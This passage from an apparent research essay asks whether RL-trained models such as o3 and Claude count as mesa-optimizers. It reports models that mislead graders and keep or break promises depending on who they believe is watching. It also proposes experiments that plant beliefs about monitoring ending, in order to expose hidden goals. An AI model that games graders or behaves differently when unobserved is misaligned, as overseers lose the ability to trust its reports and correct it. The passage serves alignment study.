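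Højmark and colleagues' results make the habit explanation less convincing for o3 than for the Claude models Greenblatt describes. Although habits can explain a misleading report, they can't explain why a model keeps or breaks its promise depending on who it thinks is grading. A general tendency to satisfy graders could still develop out of many separate habits, so the two explanations overlap, and neither requires a hidden goal.

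### Is any of this a mesa-optimizer?

A mesa-optimizer in the sense that matters here needs both an internal search and an objective that stays the same when the prompt changes.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident clearly searched, trying one approach after another for days, although much of this took place in written text instead of inside the network. Højmark and colleagues summarize evidence from Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 represents something like an objective. Anthropic found that the model internally distinguishes environments where cheating is easy from those where it is hard, and that suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behavior and reduced the reward it earned in training.

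But a model can represent what its grader likes without having the goal of pleasing it, just as a student can know what an examiner likes without caring about marks. Of the results so far, the promise experiment comes closest to showing a mesa-objective, because the criterion that decided between honesty and lying was not in the prompt and overrode what the model believed its developers wanted. However, the researchers found this criterion only on coding tasks and tests of honesty, and they did not look into whether the model runs a search guided by it.

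The argument about inner optimizers needs a model whose goal differs from the base objective, which in RL is whatever the grader rewards, so a model that aims to satisfy the grader doesn't fit the argument either. If o3 learned that aim, training gave it the goal it selected for, and the mistake was in the grader. The exception is a model that satisfies the grader only to protect some other goal, like the agent on the grid that goes to corner A so that it can reach corner B later. Højmark and colleagues' measure can't distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake, because both kinds of model follow the grader while it is observing them. No evidence so far identifies another goal that o3 or the Hugging Face agents were protecting.

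Researchers could look for such a goal with the same kind of invented documents. They would teach one copy of a model that training and monitoring will continue, and another that both have ended for good. A model with only habits would behave the same in both cases. A model that pursued approval would have none left to pursue in the second case, and its behavior would be hard to predict. A model with another goal should begin to pursue it in the second case, and should pursue the same goal on unrelated tasks, even when the prompt gives it none. If researchers then blocked its usual route to that goal, it should find another route.

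To count as a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense, the model should also represent the goal internally, so that changing the representation makes it plan for a different outcome instead of just performing worse. Running the same tests on the base model and on copies saved early in RL would show where the goal came from. If the base model already had the goal on some prompts, RL would have selected an existing character. If the goal appeared only late in RL, the case that RL created an inner optimizer would be much stronger.

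A negative result would be harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked, so a model that showed no hidden goal might not have absorbed the documents. They also worry that more capable models will recognize a belief as planted and hide the behavior they would otherwise have shown.
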